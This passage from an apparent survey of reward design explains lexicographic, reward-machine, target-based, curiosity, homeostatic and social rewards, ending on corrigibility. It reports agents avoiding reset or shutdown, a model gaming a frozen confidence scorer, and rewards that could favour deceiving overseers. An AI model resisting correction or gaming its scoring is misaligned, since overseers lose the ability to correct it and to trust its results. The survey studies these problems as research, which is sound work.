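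Slack creates its own problems. The car would now accept an extra accident in every 10,000 trips even if the bold policy earned only one cent more. The choice can also depend on options that the agent never takes. Suppose the firm adds a very slow policy with 0.85 accidents per 1,000 trips and earnings of 1. The safest rate is now 0.85, so only rates up to 1.05 count as safe enough. The bold policy no longer qualifies, and the car switches to the cautious one. No fixed ranking of the three policies would produce both choices.

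Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, turned ranked rewards with slack into general learning algorithms. In the simplest version, the agent keeps a table of values for each reward. To choose an action, it keeps only the actions whose value for the top reward is within a tolerance $\tau$ (tau) of the best. From those it keeps the ones within $\tau$ of the best for the next reward, and so on down the list. It chooses at random among whatever is left, and now and then tries a completely random action to explore. After each step it updates its value for reward $i$:

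$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\left(r_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in \Delta_i} Q_i(s',a')\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ (alpha) sets how far each update moves the old estimate, $s'$ is the next state, and $\Delta_i$ is the set of actions in that state that pass the filters for all higher-ranked rewards. Without the restriction to $\Delta_i$, the agent would estimate its future speed as if safety would no longer limit its actions.

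Skalse and colleagues prove that in a finite world this method finds a policy that respects the ranking if $\tau$ is smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions. A designer generally can't know that gap in advance. They also prove that, for the top two rewards, any tolerance lowers the return by at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a tolerance of 0.1 at each step could therefore lower the return by as much as 10.

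A second family of their algorithms adjusts the policy directly and uses prices, as in the courier example. The limit is the level the agent has reached on the higher-ranked reward, minus a small tolerance, so the designer doesn't need to know beforehand how safe the agent can be.

The researchers compared three of their algorithms with three constrained ones, running each ten times in each of three environments. In a pole-balancing task where the cart had to stay inside a safe zone, all the ranked agents learned fairly safe behavior, and one earned about as much reward as agents that ignored safety. In a grid with unsafe squares, where one step in ten went in a random direction, one ranked agent was the safest but earned no reward. The other two were about as safe as two of the constrained agents and earned more reward than either.

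The third task was to drive a car through a busy junction, with a reward of 10 for arriving and a penalty of 1 for each collision. Every algorithm got better at arriving but still crashed about as often as an agent acting at random. Skalse and colleagues say that the ranked agents "fail gracefully", because they improve on the second priority when the first is too hard. That description seems generous when the first priority is avoiding crashes. The ranking was correct, but the agents failed to learn its most important part, so putting safety first in the reward function does not guarantee a safe agent.

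The designer also has to decide which objective comes first. Skalse and colleagues, like Shakerinava and colleagues, mention Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which rank preventing harm to humans, including harm through inaction, above obeying orders. A robot that followed this ranking with no slack would ignore every order as long as it could reduce anyone's risk of harm even slightly. The algorithms learn to follow whatever ranking the designer specifies, whether or not it is sensible.

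### Reward machines

A reward machine gives the reward function a small memory. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe one for a robot that must fetch coffee and bring it to an office without breaking any decorations on the way. The machine has two stages and an end:

| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Robot reaches the coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
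| No coffee yet | Robot breaks a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Robot breaks a decoration | End | 0 |

Anything else leaves the stage unchanged and earns 0. Reaching the office earns 1 or 0, depending on what happened earlier. As with the pill robot, adding the memory to the state solves this, and any ordinary algorithm can then learn from the reward.

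Ordinary algorithms learn slowly here because the robot earns nothing until it happens to do both steps in order. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that programmers write the reward function themselves and have little reason to hide it from the agent. In their main method, the training program uses the machine to work out what each move would have earned at every stage. Suppose the robot wanders into the office without coffee. An ordinary learner finds out only that this earned nothing. The program also records that the same move would have earned 1 with coffee in hand, and updates the value for that stage too:

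$$Q(s,\bar u,a) \leftarrow Q(s,\bar u,a) + \alpha\left(\bar r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',\bar u',a') - Q(s,\bar u,a)\right)$$

It makes this update for every stage $\bar u$, using the reward $\bar r$ and next stage $\bar u'$ that the machine would have produced from that stage. The robot may therefore have learned the way to the office before it first finds the coffee.

The gain was largest on a simulated running robot with six joints, which had to run back and forth between two points as often as it could in 1,000 steps. By the end of learning, it averaged 9 laps across 20 training runs. The ordinary learner, which also had the stage as part of its state, was still no better than random after 30 million steps.

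Another method trains a separate policy for each move between stages. A robot trained this way completed about 6 laps, because it ran at full speed to each point and overshot. The robot trained with the main method learned to slow down before turning. Separate policies worked better when the task was to reach a single distant point through several markers. They got the robot there in fewer than 90 steps, while the main method was unreliable and took 120 steps in some runs.

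The researchers also compute shaping rewards automatically from the machine. With a discount factor of 0.9, a coffee robot that does not yet have coffee gets 0.09 for each step it stays without it and 0.9 for breaking a decoration. This does not favor breaking decorations, because wandering forever without coffee gives 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9 in total, the same as breaking one at once. These rewards add up to 0.9 whatever the robot does, so only the delivery makes a difference. The shaping rewards sped up ordinary learning in grid worlds but did not help in worlds with continuous motion.

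Reward machines need more computation, since the program makes an update for every stage. They also can't keep an unlimited count, such as how many times the robot has visited a room. For safety, the bigger difficulty is probably writing the detector that a reward machine needs for each event. A detector for "reached the office" is easy to write in a grid world, but one for "misled the user" would be about as hard as the reward function itself.

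### Programs that score a whole game

A full program can count and can score a long record of behavior. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) used such programs in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* to study the goals people invent. They showed participants a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent a single-player game with a score. They collected 98 games and translated each by hand into a program that describes what the player should do and how many points that earns. One participant's game was to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

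Five structures, such as throwing a ball so that it lands in a bin, made up almost half of all the structures the researchers counted in the games. But half of the 126 different structures appeared only once. This variety is hard to capture with a fixed list of rewards.

The model in this study learns which programs resemble human goals. It scores each program with a weighted sum of 89 features, such as the program's size and whether any part is redundant. Training sets the weights so that the human games score higher than randomly damaged copies of them. An evolutionary search then changes and recombines programs and keeps the high-scoring ones.

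The researchers generated 2,000 games and had 100 people rate some of them alongside human-made ones. When a generated game was of the same general type as a human-made game, its ratings did not differ significantly from those of human-made games on any of seven measures, including fun and human-likeness. Games of types that no participant had invented seemed less human-like and less fun to watch. Raters judged only the games, so the study doesn't show how well an agent would learn from these programs or whether it would find loopholes in them. Abel and Ho consider the approach consistent with Sutton's reward hypothesis because the program still turns behavior into a score.

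### Aiming for a target

Most rewards imply that more is always better. For a designer who wants exactly three apples, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a running total called the stock to the agent's state. The stock starts at minus the target, here −3, and rises by 1 with each apple. The agent tries to finish with a stock as close to zero as possible. A designer can ask the same trained agent for two apples by starting it at −2. (When later rewards count for less, the program also divides the stock by the discount factor at each step.)

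An average return is not enough to choose actions for such a goal. A sure 3 and an even chance of 0 or 6 have the same average, but the gamble always misses the target by 3. The agent therefore learns the whole distribution of possible returns $G$ for each action and chooses the action that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[f(c + G)], \qquad f(x) = -|x|$$

where $c$ is the current stock. Other choices of $f$ give other goals. For a total between 3 and 5, the formula gives 0 anywhere inside the range, −1 for a total of 2 and −2 for a total of 7.

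The experiments tested exact targets and lower bounds, not two-sided ranges. In a small grid with a reward of 2 in one corner and −1 in another, an agent averaged 6.95 for a target of 7 and −3.96 for a target of −4. The researchers then trained an agent on the video game Pong, where hitting a target can mean letting the opponent score. They cut the games to 25 seconds because discounting makes later points count for little. For targets of 2, 1, −1 and −4, the agent averaged 1.90, 0.88, −1.03 and −3.97. But for a target of 4 it averaged only 2.26, which the researchers attributed to a shortage of useful training data for high scores.

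Lower bounds caused more trouble. In another grid, the agent had to collect at least a given amount and then finish quickly, with a penalty for falling short. When the amount was 1, the agent collected 1.41 on average and took 11.6 steps, although 8 would have been enough. When the researchers made the penalty ten times larger, it collected 3.38. They suggest that the penalty multiplies small errors in the agent's estimates, so the agent keeps collecting to be safe. Setting a threshold may therefore not make an agent stop once it has enough.

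Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that many goals with a target are equivalent to an ordinary reward once the state includes the stock. For example, if the target is three apples and there is no discount, the agent gets +1 for each of the first three apples and −1 for each one after that. Models of hunger and other bodily needs use the same construction.

### Language models with several objectives

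These agents learned in grids, simple simulators and one video game. Training a large language model on several objectives can require too much computation. Some methods compute a separate training signal for each objective and then look for a change to the network that balances them. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) states that the computation for one such method grows with the number of parameters times the square of the number of objectives, and calls this prohibitive for models with billions of parameters. The paper proposes an algorithm that needs less computation and is meant for models of that size.

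In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models would respect targets without being trained for the task. They gave two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten runs each of 100 steps on every task. In one task, a quantity drifts at random and the model chooses how much to add at each step to keep it near a target. Each unit added increases the reward by 1, and each unit of distance from the target subtracts 10 once the quantity is more than 10 away. The models saw these rewards as text but were not trained on them.

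Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity. With two independent quantities, they often handled both well for a while and then let one grow far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept the first quantity close to its target but added 15 units to the second, then 20, then 25. By step 99 it was adding 325, and the second quantity was almost 11,000 above its target. That addition brought a reward of 325 and a penalty of about 110,000.

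The model lost reward by doing this, so it was not specification gaming. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been continuing the pattern of their own earlier answers, which would fit the steady steps of five. They published example logs without overall failure rates, and newer models may do better. But the runs show that a model can end up pursuing one objective without limit even when it receives a separate score for each objective and has handled the task correctly for dozens of steps.

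Another of their explanations is that developers train models on weighted sums, which are often highest when a model puts all its effort into one objective. They propose rewards with diminishing returns instead. If an agent divides 10 units of effort between two objectives and the reward is the sum of the square roots, an even split earns 4.47 and putting everything into one earns 3.16. A developer who gives a language model one reward per answer could do this without a new algorithm by taking the square root of each objective's score before adding them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose have not tested whether training this way would prevent the runaway behavior.

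## Simulated agents rewarded for curiosity, bodily balance or others' welfare

The rewards described so far, however complicated, measured something the designer wanted. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked whether rewards have to do this. For example, they asked whether a designer who wants an agent to eat as often as possible should reward it just for eating, or whether another reward would work better.

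### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues separate two scores that designers usually treat as one. The designer has a fitness function $F$, which scores everything the agent does in its lifetime. The agent learns from a reward function $r$ and never receives $F$. The optimal reward is the one whose agent ends up with the highest fitness on average:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R}\ \mathbb{E}[F(h)]$$

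Here $R$ is the set of reward functions the designer is willing to try, and $h$ is the history of an agent that learns from $r$ in an environment drawn at random from those the designer cares about. Similarly, in natural selection, reproductive success determines which inborn rewards survive, but an animal learns from food, pain and play.

Their first experiment used the original version of the hungry-thirsty world that Booth and colleagues later gave to their participants. The grid was larger, at six squares by six, and the agent lived for 75,000 steps. It gained one point of fitness for every step on which it wasn't hungry, and drinking earned no fitness at all. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each made of four numbers. This was the best:

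| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, being thirsty lowers the reward by a further 0.04 per step, although the designer's measure does not include thirst. Every reward function that beat the best one that did not depend on thirst had a penalty of this kind, and fitness was highest when the penalty was exactly 0.04. With some other reward functions, the agent was thirsty far less often but had lower fitness, because it drank when it should have been eating.

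Being hungry but not thirsty earns the agent slightly less than zero, so drinking is better than staying thirsty but still worse than eating. The agent therefore has no reason to drink forever, unlike an agent with the reward function of one of Booth's participants.

An agent that received a reward of 1 when it was not hungry and 0 otherwise did very badly, even though this reward describes the designer's goal perfectly. Singh and colleagues suspect that the agent explored too little. Small penalties soon make the actions an agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't, so it keeps trying new ones. A reward of 0 for most actions doesn't have this effect.

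In a second experiment, the food was inside two boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat at once before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent 0.01 when a box was half open and 0.05 otherwise, so opening boxes reduced the penalty even when they were empty. These agents practiced on empty boxes and ate at nearly their full rate as soon as food appeared, while agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning then. The search selected for this practice, which an observer might have called play, because it scored agents over their whole lives.

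### Why a different reward can work better

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that these gains arise because the agent is limited. Given unlimited time and computing power, an agent rewarded only for eating would work out for itself that it needs to drink. A real agent can't always do this, and a well-chosen reward partly makes up for it.

They tested this with a simulated bird looking for worms in three dead-end corridors. The designer's reward is 1 per worm. When the bird eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor, up to eight steps of planning away. A bird that plans only three steps ahead often sees no reward in any direction, so it moves at random. The alternative reward adds a bonus for doing things the bird hasn't done lately:

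$$r(s,a) = \beta_E \cdot \text{fed}(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a)}\right)$$

where $\text{fed}(s)$ is 1 if the bird has just eaten and $c(s,a)$ is the number of steps since it last took action $a$ in state $s$. Repeating an action immediately earns no bonus, while one it last took ten steps ago earns 0.9 times $\beta_c$. This makes the bird search the corridors systematically. For some planning depths, it did as well as or better than a bird that planned two steps further with the designer's reward. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, no other reward did better than the designer's.

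The difference was larger when the bird could plan ahead without limit but couldn't see the worm until they were in the same place, and couldn't remember which corridors it had checked.

| Agent | Average steps per worm |
|---|---|
| Designer's reward (1 per worm) | 116,000 |
| Random moves | 167 |
| Best internal reward | 13 |
| Agent that remembers where it has looked | 9 |

In the best internal reward, the weight on novelty was nearly seven times the weight on worms, so a person reading the reward function would probably guess that the designer wanted the agent to patrol.

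The optimal reward function depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task. Booth and colleagues found that, with the same reward function in the hungry-thirsty world, an agent spent about 139,000 steps without hunger over a training run with one standard algorithm and about 15,000 with another. For two of the four algorithms they compared, the best of 107 reward functions was the one that simply measured performance on the task.

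This line of work has two limits as a guide to choosing rewards for powerful agents. Sorg and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink as agents become less limited, and a superintelligent agent would have few limits. The method also assumes that the designer can already write down a correct $F$. If $F$ counts paperclips, the search will find the reward that produces the most paperclips, and that reward might include a bonus for exploration.

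### Rewards for surprise

Sorg's bonus for novelty works in a world of nine squares. In a video game almost every screen is slightly different from every earlier one, so counting visits isn't enough. The usual substitute is to reward the agent for being surprised. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) trained a network to predict what would happen after each action and used its error as the reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, write the general form as

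$$r_t = -\log p(\phi(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t, a_t)$$

where $x_t$ is what the agent sees, $a_t$ is its action, and $\phi$ is a network that condenses the picture into a shorter list of features. Suppose the agent opens a door for the first time and had given what it finds a probability of 1/16. It earns ln 16 = 2.77. After many visits it predicts the room with a probability of 0.95 and earns 0.05, so it goes elsewhere.

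Burda and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, without the game's score or even a signal that the game had ended. In 75 percent of the Atari games, the curious agents scored higher than agents acting at random. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the pattern of remaining bricks gets harder to predict as the player does better, so a curious agent also collects points. When curious agents played each other at Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's software.

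These successes depend partly on how the games were designed. Burda and colleagues point out that a good game leads the player from one new thing to the next, so an agent that seeks novelty often scores points too. Where it doesn't, as in Atlantis and an ice hockey game, a curious agent could do worse than one that acts at random.

The agents also learned to avoid dying, although nobody rewarded them for it. Death sent them back to the start of the game, where they could already predict everything. This side effect could be a problem for a designer who wants to be able to stop and reset an agent.

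Curiosity is most useful when added to a rare reward. In a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last, ordinary agents never found the reward, while agents with a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time.

### The television problem

Some events stay surprising no matter how much the agent learns. If a television shows one of 16 channels at random whenever the agent presses a button, the best possible prediction gives each channel a probability of 1/16, so every press earns a reward of 2.77. Burda and colleagues put such a television in their maze, and it slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal.

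*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), from the same group, describes the same problem without a television. The experiment used Montezuma's Revenge, the game in which an agent with a learned reward had stayed on a ladder, in a version that sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random. An agent rewarded for prediction errors moved back and forth between two rooms, because at the boundary it could never predict which room it would be in after its next step.

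Their solution was to change what the agent has to predict. One network, $f$, gets random weights that never change. A second network, $\hat f$, learns to imitate the first one's output on the screens the agent has seen, and the bonus is its error:

$$b(x) = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The error is large on unfamiliar screens and small on familiar ones. The agent no longer has to predict the future, so random events don't by themselves produce an error. When the agent is at the boundary between the two rooms, both soon become familiar and the bonus disappears.

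| Average score | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2,497 | 105 | 0 |
| Bonus for errors about the future | 400 | 33 | 1,712 |
| Bonus for errors about the fixed network | 8,152 | 8,666 | 1,859 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 69,571 | 1,188 |

On three other games the new bonus made little difference. In one of them, Pitfall!, no agent found any points at all.

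Burda and colleagues also had to decide whether to count future rewards past "game over". If the sum of future curiosity bonuses stops there, the agent avoids risky jumps. If the sum of future points continues, the agent can collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. They therefore gave the agent one value function for bonuses, which continues past a death, and another for points, which doesn't, and added the two together.

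After collecting all the points they could reliably get, the trained agents would jump back and forth over a moving skull or step on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and survive. A household robot with this novelty bonus might keep returning to the top of the stairs for the same reason.

It is harder to say how much of the progress came from the bonus. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses with the same, stronger learning algorithm. An older bonus based on estimated visit counts then matched the recent ones on Montezuma's Revenge, reaching 5,000 points. The paper tested the fixed-network bonus without the other techniques that Burda and colleagues had combined with it.

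### Rewarding progress in place of surprise

The fixed network is only a partial cure, because a screen full of fresh static is always unfamiliar. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) has the agent estimate how much of its error is unlearnable noise and subtracts that from the reward. Another idea, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is to reward improvement in the agent's predictions. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) gives the formula as

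$$r_t = \log p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \hat\theta_t) - \log p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \hat\theta_{t-1})$$

where $\hat\theta_{t-1}$ and $\hat\theta_t$ are the agent's model of the world before and after it learns from the new observation. The television earns nothing, since its channels have a probability of 1/16 both times. If learning raises the probability of a new room from 1/16 to 1/4, the agent earns ln 4 = 1.39.

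In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) built a practical version in which a second network predicts how large the error would have been before the latest update. One test uses a car in a valley, with its possible positions and speeds divided into 100 regions. In the noisy version of this test, an extra action freezes the car and shows the agent random numbers.

| Reward | Regions visited, no noise | Regions visited, noise |
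|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 91% | 13% |
| Error about a fixed network | 46% | 28% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33% | 13% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91% | 61% |
| Improvement in prediction | 77% | 67% |

Noise hurt the reward for improvement least, but without noise that reward led to less exploration than some others. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also small compared with the variation between its five runs. A television had barely affected the method that subtracts noise in its inventors' own grid worlds, so results in this field depend on the test. Hou and colleagues still call the problem open.

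*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* identifies another obstacle for networks that can learn from their input without changing their weights, such as language models. Such a network predicts each observation once, before seeing it. The formula also needs a prediction of the same observation made after the network has learned from it, so the network's ordinary prediction errors aren't enough.

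Curiosity rewards break two assumptions of the standard form. They depend on what the agent has learned as well as what it does, and they change as it learns, so the same room can earn 2.77 on Monday and 0.05 on Friday. Byrnes therefore counts curiosity as an exception among published rewards, but that doesn't settle whether his worry about concealment applies to it.

### Bodily needs

A reward can also depend on the agent's own condition. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, model an animal whose body has several quantities to keep near a setpoint, such as blood sugar, water and temperature. The distance from the setpoints is the animal's drive:

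$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

$h_i$ is the current level of quantity $i$, and $h_i^*$ is its setpoint. The reward for an outcome that changes the body's state $H$ by $K$ is the reduction in drive, $r = D(H) - D(H + K)$.

With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive for a single need is the square of the shortfall. A meal adds 4 units of energy.

| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
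|---|---|---|---|
| 10 below the setpoint | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 5 below | 25 | 1 | 24 |
| 2 below | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| At the setpoint | 0 | 16 | −16 |

The same meal gives a starving animal a reward of 64 but punishes a full one. The reward also depends on other needs. If the animal in the first row is also 10 units short of water, the meal lowers its drive only from 141 to 106, a reward of 35. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to people not playing chess on an empty stomach.

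They prove that an animal which maximizes this reward also keeps its body as close to the setpoints as it can, provided that it discounts the future. In discrete steps, the discounted sum of rewards equals

$$D_0 - (1-\gamma)\,(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots)$$

so a higher return means smaller deviations. Without discounting, the bracket has a weight of zero. Only the starting and final states then count, and the animal could starve for a week at no cost if it ate well at the end.

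In simulation, 100,000 agents started 30 units from a setpoint with no knowledge of which actions were harmful. Over 1,500 steps, none strayed more than 61 units from the setpoint, and on average they settled at it. Because each further unit of deviation is penalized more than the last, the agents also preferred a steady supply of food to a risky one with the same average.

An agent rewarded for bodily balance can reach a point where it has had enough, which seems attractive for safety because most rewards have no such point. But the agent also takes future deviations into account. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals learned to warm themselves in advance when a cue predicted that their temperature would drop. By the same reasoning, a capable agent with a modest appetite could have good reason to guard its food supply against anyone who might interrupt it.

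The reward can also be inaccurate, because digestion is slow and the model has the animal estimate a meal's effect on its body from taste. This explains why thirsty animals in one experiment learned to peck a key for water delivered to the mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach. It also explains the appeal of saccharin, which tastes nourishing but contains no energy, an example of what an engineer would call specification gaming.

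The theory is mainly about animals, and researchers have tested it as such. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to salt appetite, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies it to long-term eating behavior.

### Rewards that a program finds or writes

Singh and colleagues tested every reward function in their set, which is only possible with small sets and small worlds. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* notes that such exhaustive search doesn't scale. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) proposed adjusting the reward while the agent is running. The reward function has adjustable weights that affect how the agent acts. The program repeatedly estimates which small change to the weights would raise the designer's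 measure, then makes that change. Training therefore adjusts a reward function that the designer would otherwise have fixed, as it does in Silver and Sutton's later proposal.

A language model can also write the reward function as code. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 proposed several reward functions for a simulated robot. The system trained a policy with each, measured how well the policy did the task, and gave GPT-4 a summary of the training so that it could improve the best reward function. The resulting reward functions beat ones written by human experts on 83 percent of 29 tasks. Many of the winning rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, which fits the finding that a good reward need not resemble the goal. People still had to supply the measure of task performance, and a mistake in it would have misdirected the whole search.

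### Confidence as a reward

Language models can also learn without an outside score, at least for a while. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewarded a model for its own confidence, measured by how strongly its predictions favored some next words over others. Small models trained this way on math problems improved about as much on math benchmarks as models trained with the correct answers.

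This can work because a model's most common answer is right more often than an answer sampled from it at random. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60 percent of the time on two thirds of the problems. On the rest, it gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 50 percent of the time. Its accuracy is 50 percent. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it gets every problem in the first group right and every problem in the second wrong, and its accuracy rises to 67 percent. But confidence doesn't indicate which group a problem belongs to, so further training can't correct the second group, where the model is now more confident in its wrong answers.

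Training can also raise confidence in ways unrelated to the problem. When Zhao and colleagues scored answers with a frozen copy of the model, the model being trained learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. The copy was very confident about that part, and accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current model avoided this in their experiments. *No Free Lunch* (2025) tested several rewards of this type and found that they helped untuned models at first, but with longer training performance fell below its starting level. Models already tuned to follow instructions gained little.

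The confidence in these experiments comes from the model's word probabilities. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found that less than 1 percent of the neurons in a layer are enough to predict moderately well, before the model writes anything, whether its answer will be right. Switching off the top 1 percent of neurons in one early layer at a time cut one model's accuracy on math problems from 75 percent to an average of 20 percent across four layers. Switching off the same number at random had almost no effect. Xu and colleagues describe the causal evidence as preliminary. They used signals from such neurons to predict confidence and guide the search for an answer, not to train the model.

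### Rewards that depend on other agents

Several agents that each learn from their own reward can do badly as a group. In a game called Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, but apples grow only if an agent cleans a polluted river, and cleaning earns no reward. Agents that learn only from their own apples leave the river dirty, and soon there are few apples to eat. In a second game, Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and selfish agents pick them until none are left.

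Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a formula that economists use for people's dislike of unequal outcomes. Among $n$ agents, agent $i$ receives

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \max(e_j - e_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \max(e_i - e_j, 0)$$

where $r_i$ is its ordinary reward and each $e$ is a running total of an agent's recent rewards. The $\alpha$ term works like envy and the $\beta$ term like guilt. Suppose there are two agents and $\beta$ is 0.2. If one has a recent total of 10 and the other, which has been cleaning, has 0, the first agent's next apple earns it 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1. It does better once the gap narrows.

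The guilt term helped in Cleanup, where it led agents to clean the river. The envy term helped in Harvest, where it led agents to punish those that took too many apples. They used a beam that removed the offenders from play for a while, so overharvesting no longer increased their reward.

The formula measures the gaps between agents, though, not how well they are doing. With $\alpha = 1$, an agent with 5 next to an agent with 9 loses 4 from its reward. It can avoid this penalty by catching up or by dragging the other agent down to 5. The guilt term has a similar flaw, since an agent with more than its neighbor can close the gap by throwing away its own apples. An agent that cared about its neighbor would want the neighbor to have more. Human sympathy seems to work differently from either term.

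Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for affecting what others do. For an agent A with a neighbor B, the bonus is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p(a_B \mid a_A, s)\ \Big\|\ \sum_{a'} p(a_B \mid a', s)\, p(a' \mid s)\Big)$$

The bonus measures how much B's likely behavior after A's actual move differs from B's behavior averaged over all the moves A might have made. If A has two moves and makes them equally often, and B goes left 90 percent of the time after one and 10 percent after the other, either move earns a bonus of 0.37. If B ignores A, the bonus is zero.

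Groups with this reward collected more apples in total in both games. One agent learned to move only when it had found apples, so its neighbor could tell from its movement that there was food out of sight. Jaques and colleagues explain that the neighbor is also learning, and has a reason to respond to a signal only if the signal is useful.

That explanation relies on the neighbor being able to find out when a signal misleads it. In these games, an agent could learn from the apples whether to trust another. But the formula itself gives the same bonus for a false signal that works as for a true one. None of the experiments with curious, hungry or envious agents included an overseer who could correct the agent and whom the agent could benefit from deceiving. They therefore don't show how any of these rewards would affect an agent's honesty toward the people in charge of it.

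## Tests of rewards meant to keep an agent cautious and correctable

Some reward designs are based on the assumption that the designer has made a mistake. They are meant to stop an agent from doing permanent damage before anyone notices the mistake, or from interfering when people try to fix it. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. An agent that maximizes cumulative reward usually has a reason to resist, because it receives no more reward once it is off.

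### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer who builds a robot to travel to a target. She expects it to cross only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favors dirt paths over lawns. The robot then comes across lava. The reward function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally drives straight through.

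Their robot instead treats the reward function as a clue to what Alice wants. It assumes only that she picked rewards that lead to good behavior in the places she had in mind. Its belief about the true weights $w$ on the different kinds of terrain is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the set of weights Alice wrote, $\tilde M$ is the world she designed them for, and $\tilde\phi$ is how much of each terrain the robot crosses there when it follows them. $P(w)$ is the robot's prior belief about $w$, and $\beta$ is how good a designer it thinks Alice is. Dividing by $\tilde Z(w)$ stops the robot from favoring weights that would make every possible behavior look good. Because Alice's world had no lava in it, her reward function doesn't change the robot's belief about the lava weight.

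Suppose the short route is worth 8 plus the value of one square of lava, and the detour is worth 6. Alice's function gives lava a weight of 0, so the literal robot takes the short route. The uncertain robot assigns equal probability to lava being worth −10, 0 or +10. The short route is still worth 8 on average, so uncertainty alone doesn't change which route the robot takes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case, in which the short route is worth −2, so it takes the detour.

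They tested this on grid maps. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava and saw each square as 50 sensor readings. It still avoided the lava when Alice's reward was a function of those raw readings. All the methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

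The main objection is that a robot that assumes the worst about anything new will also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this and expect that the robot will need to ask the designer when it is in doubt. But agents may not learn to ask without being taught. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) included tasks with an ambiguous contact, and none of the trained variants learned to ask about them.

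### Assistance games

An assistance game builds the uncertainty into training. A person and an AI assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the goal $\theta$ that the reward depends on. Training looks for a policy for the assistant that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

where $a^H_t$ is the person's action and $a^R_t$ the assistant's. The assistant has to work out $\theta$ from what the person does.

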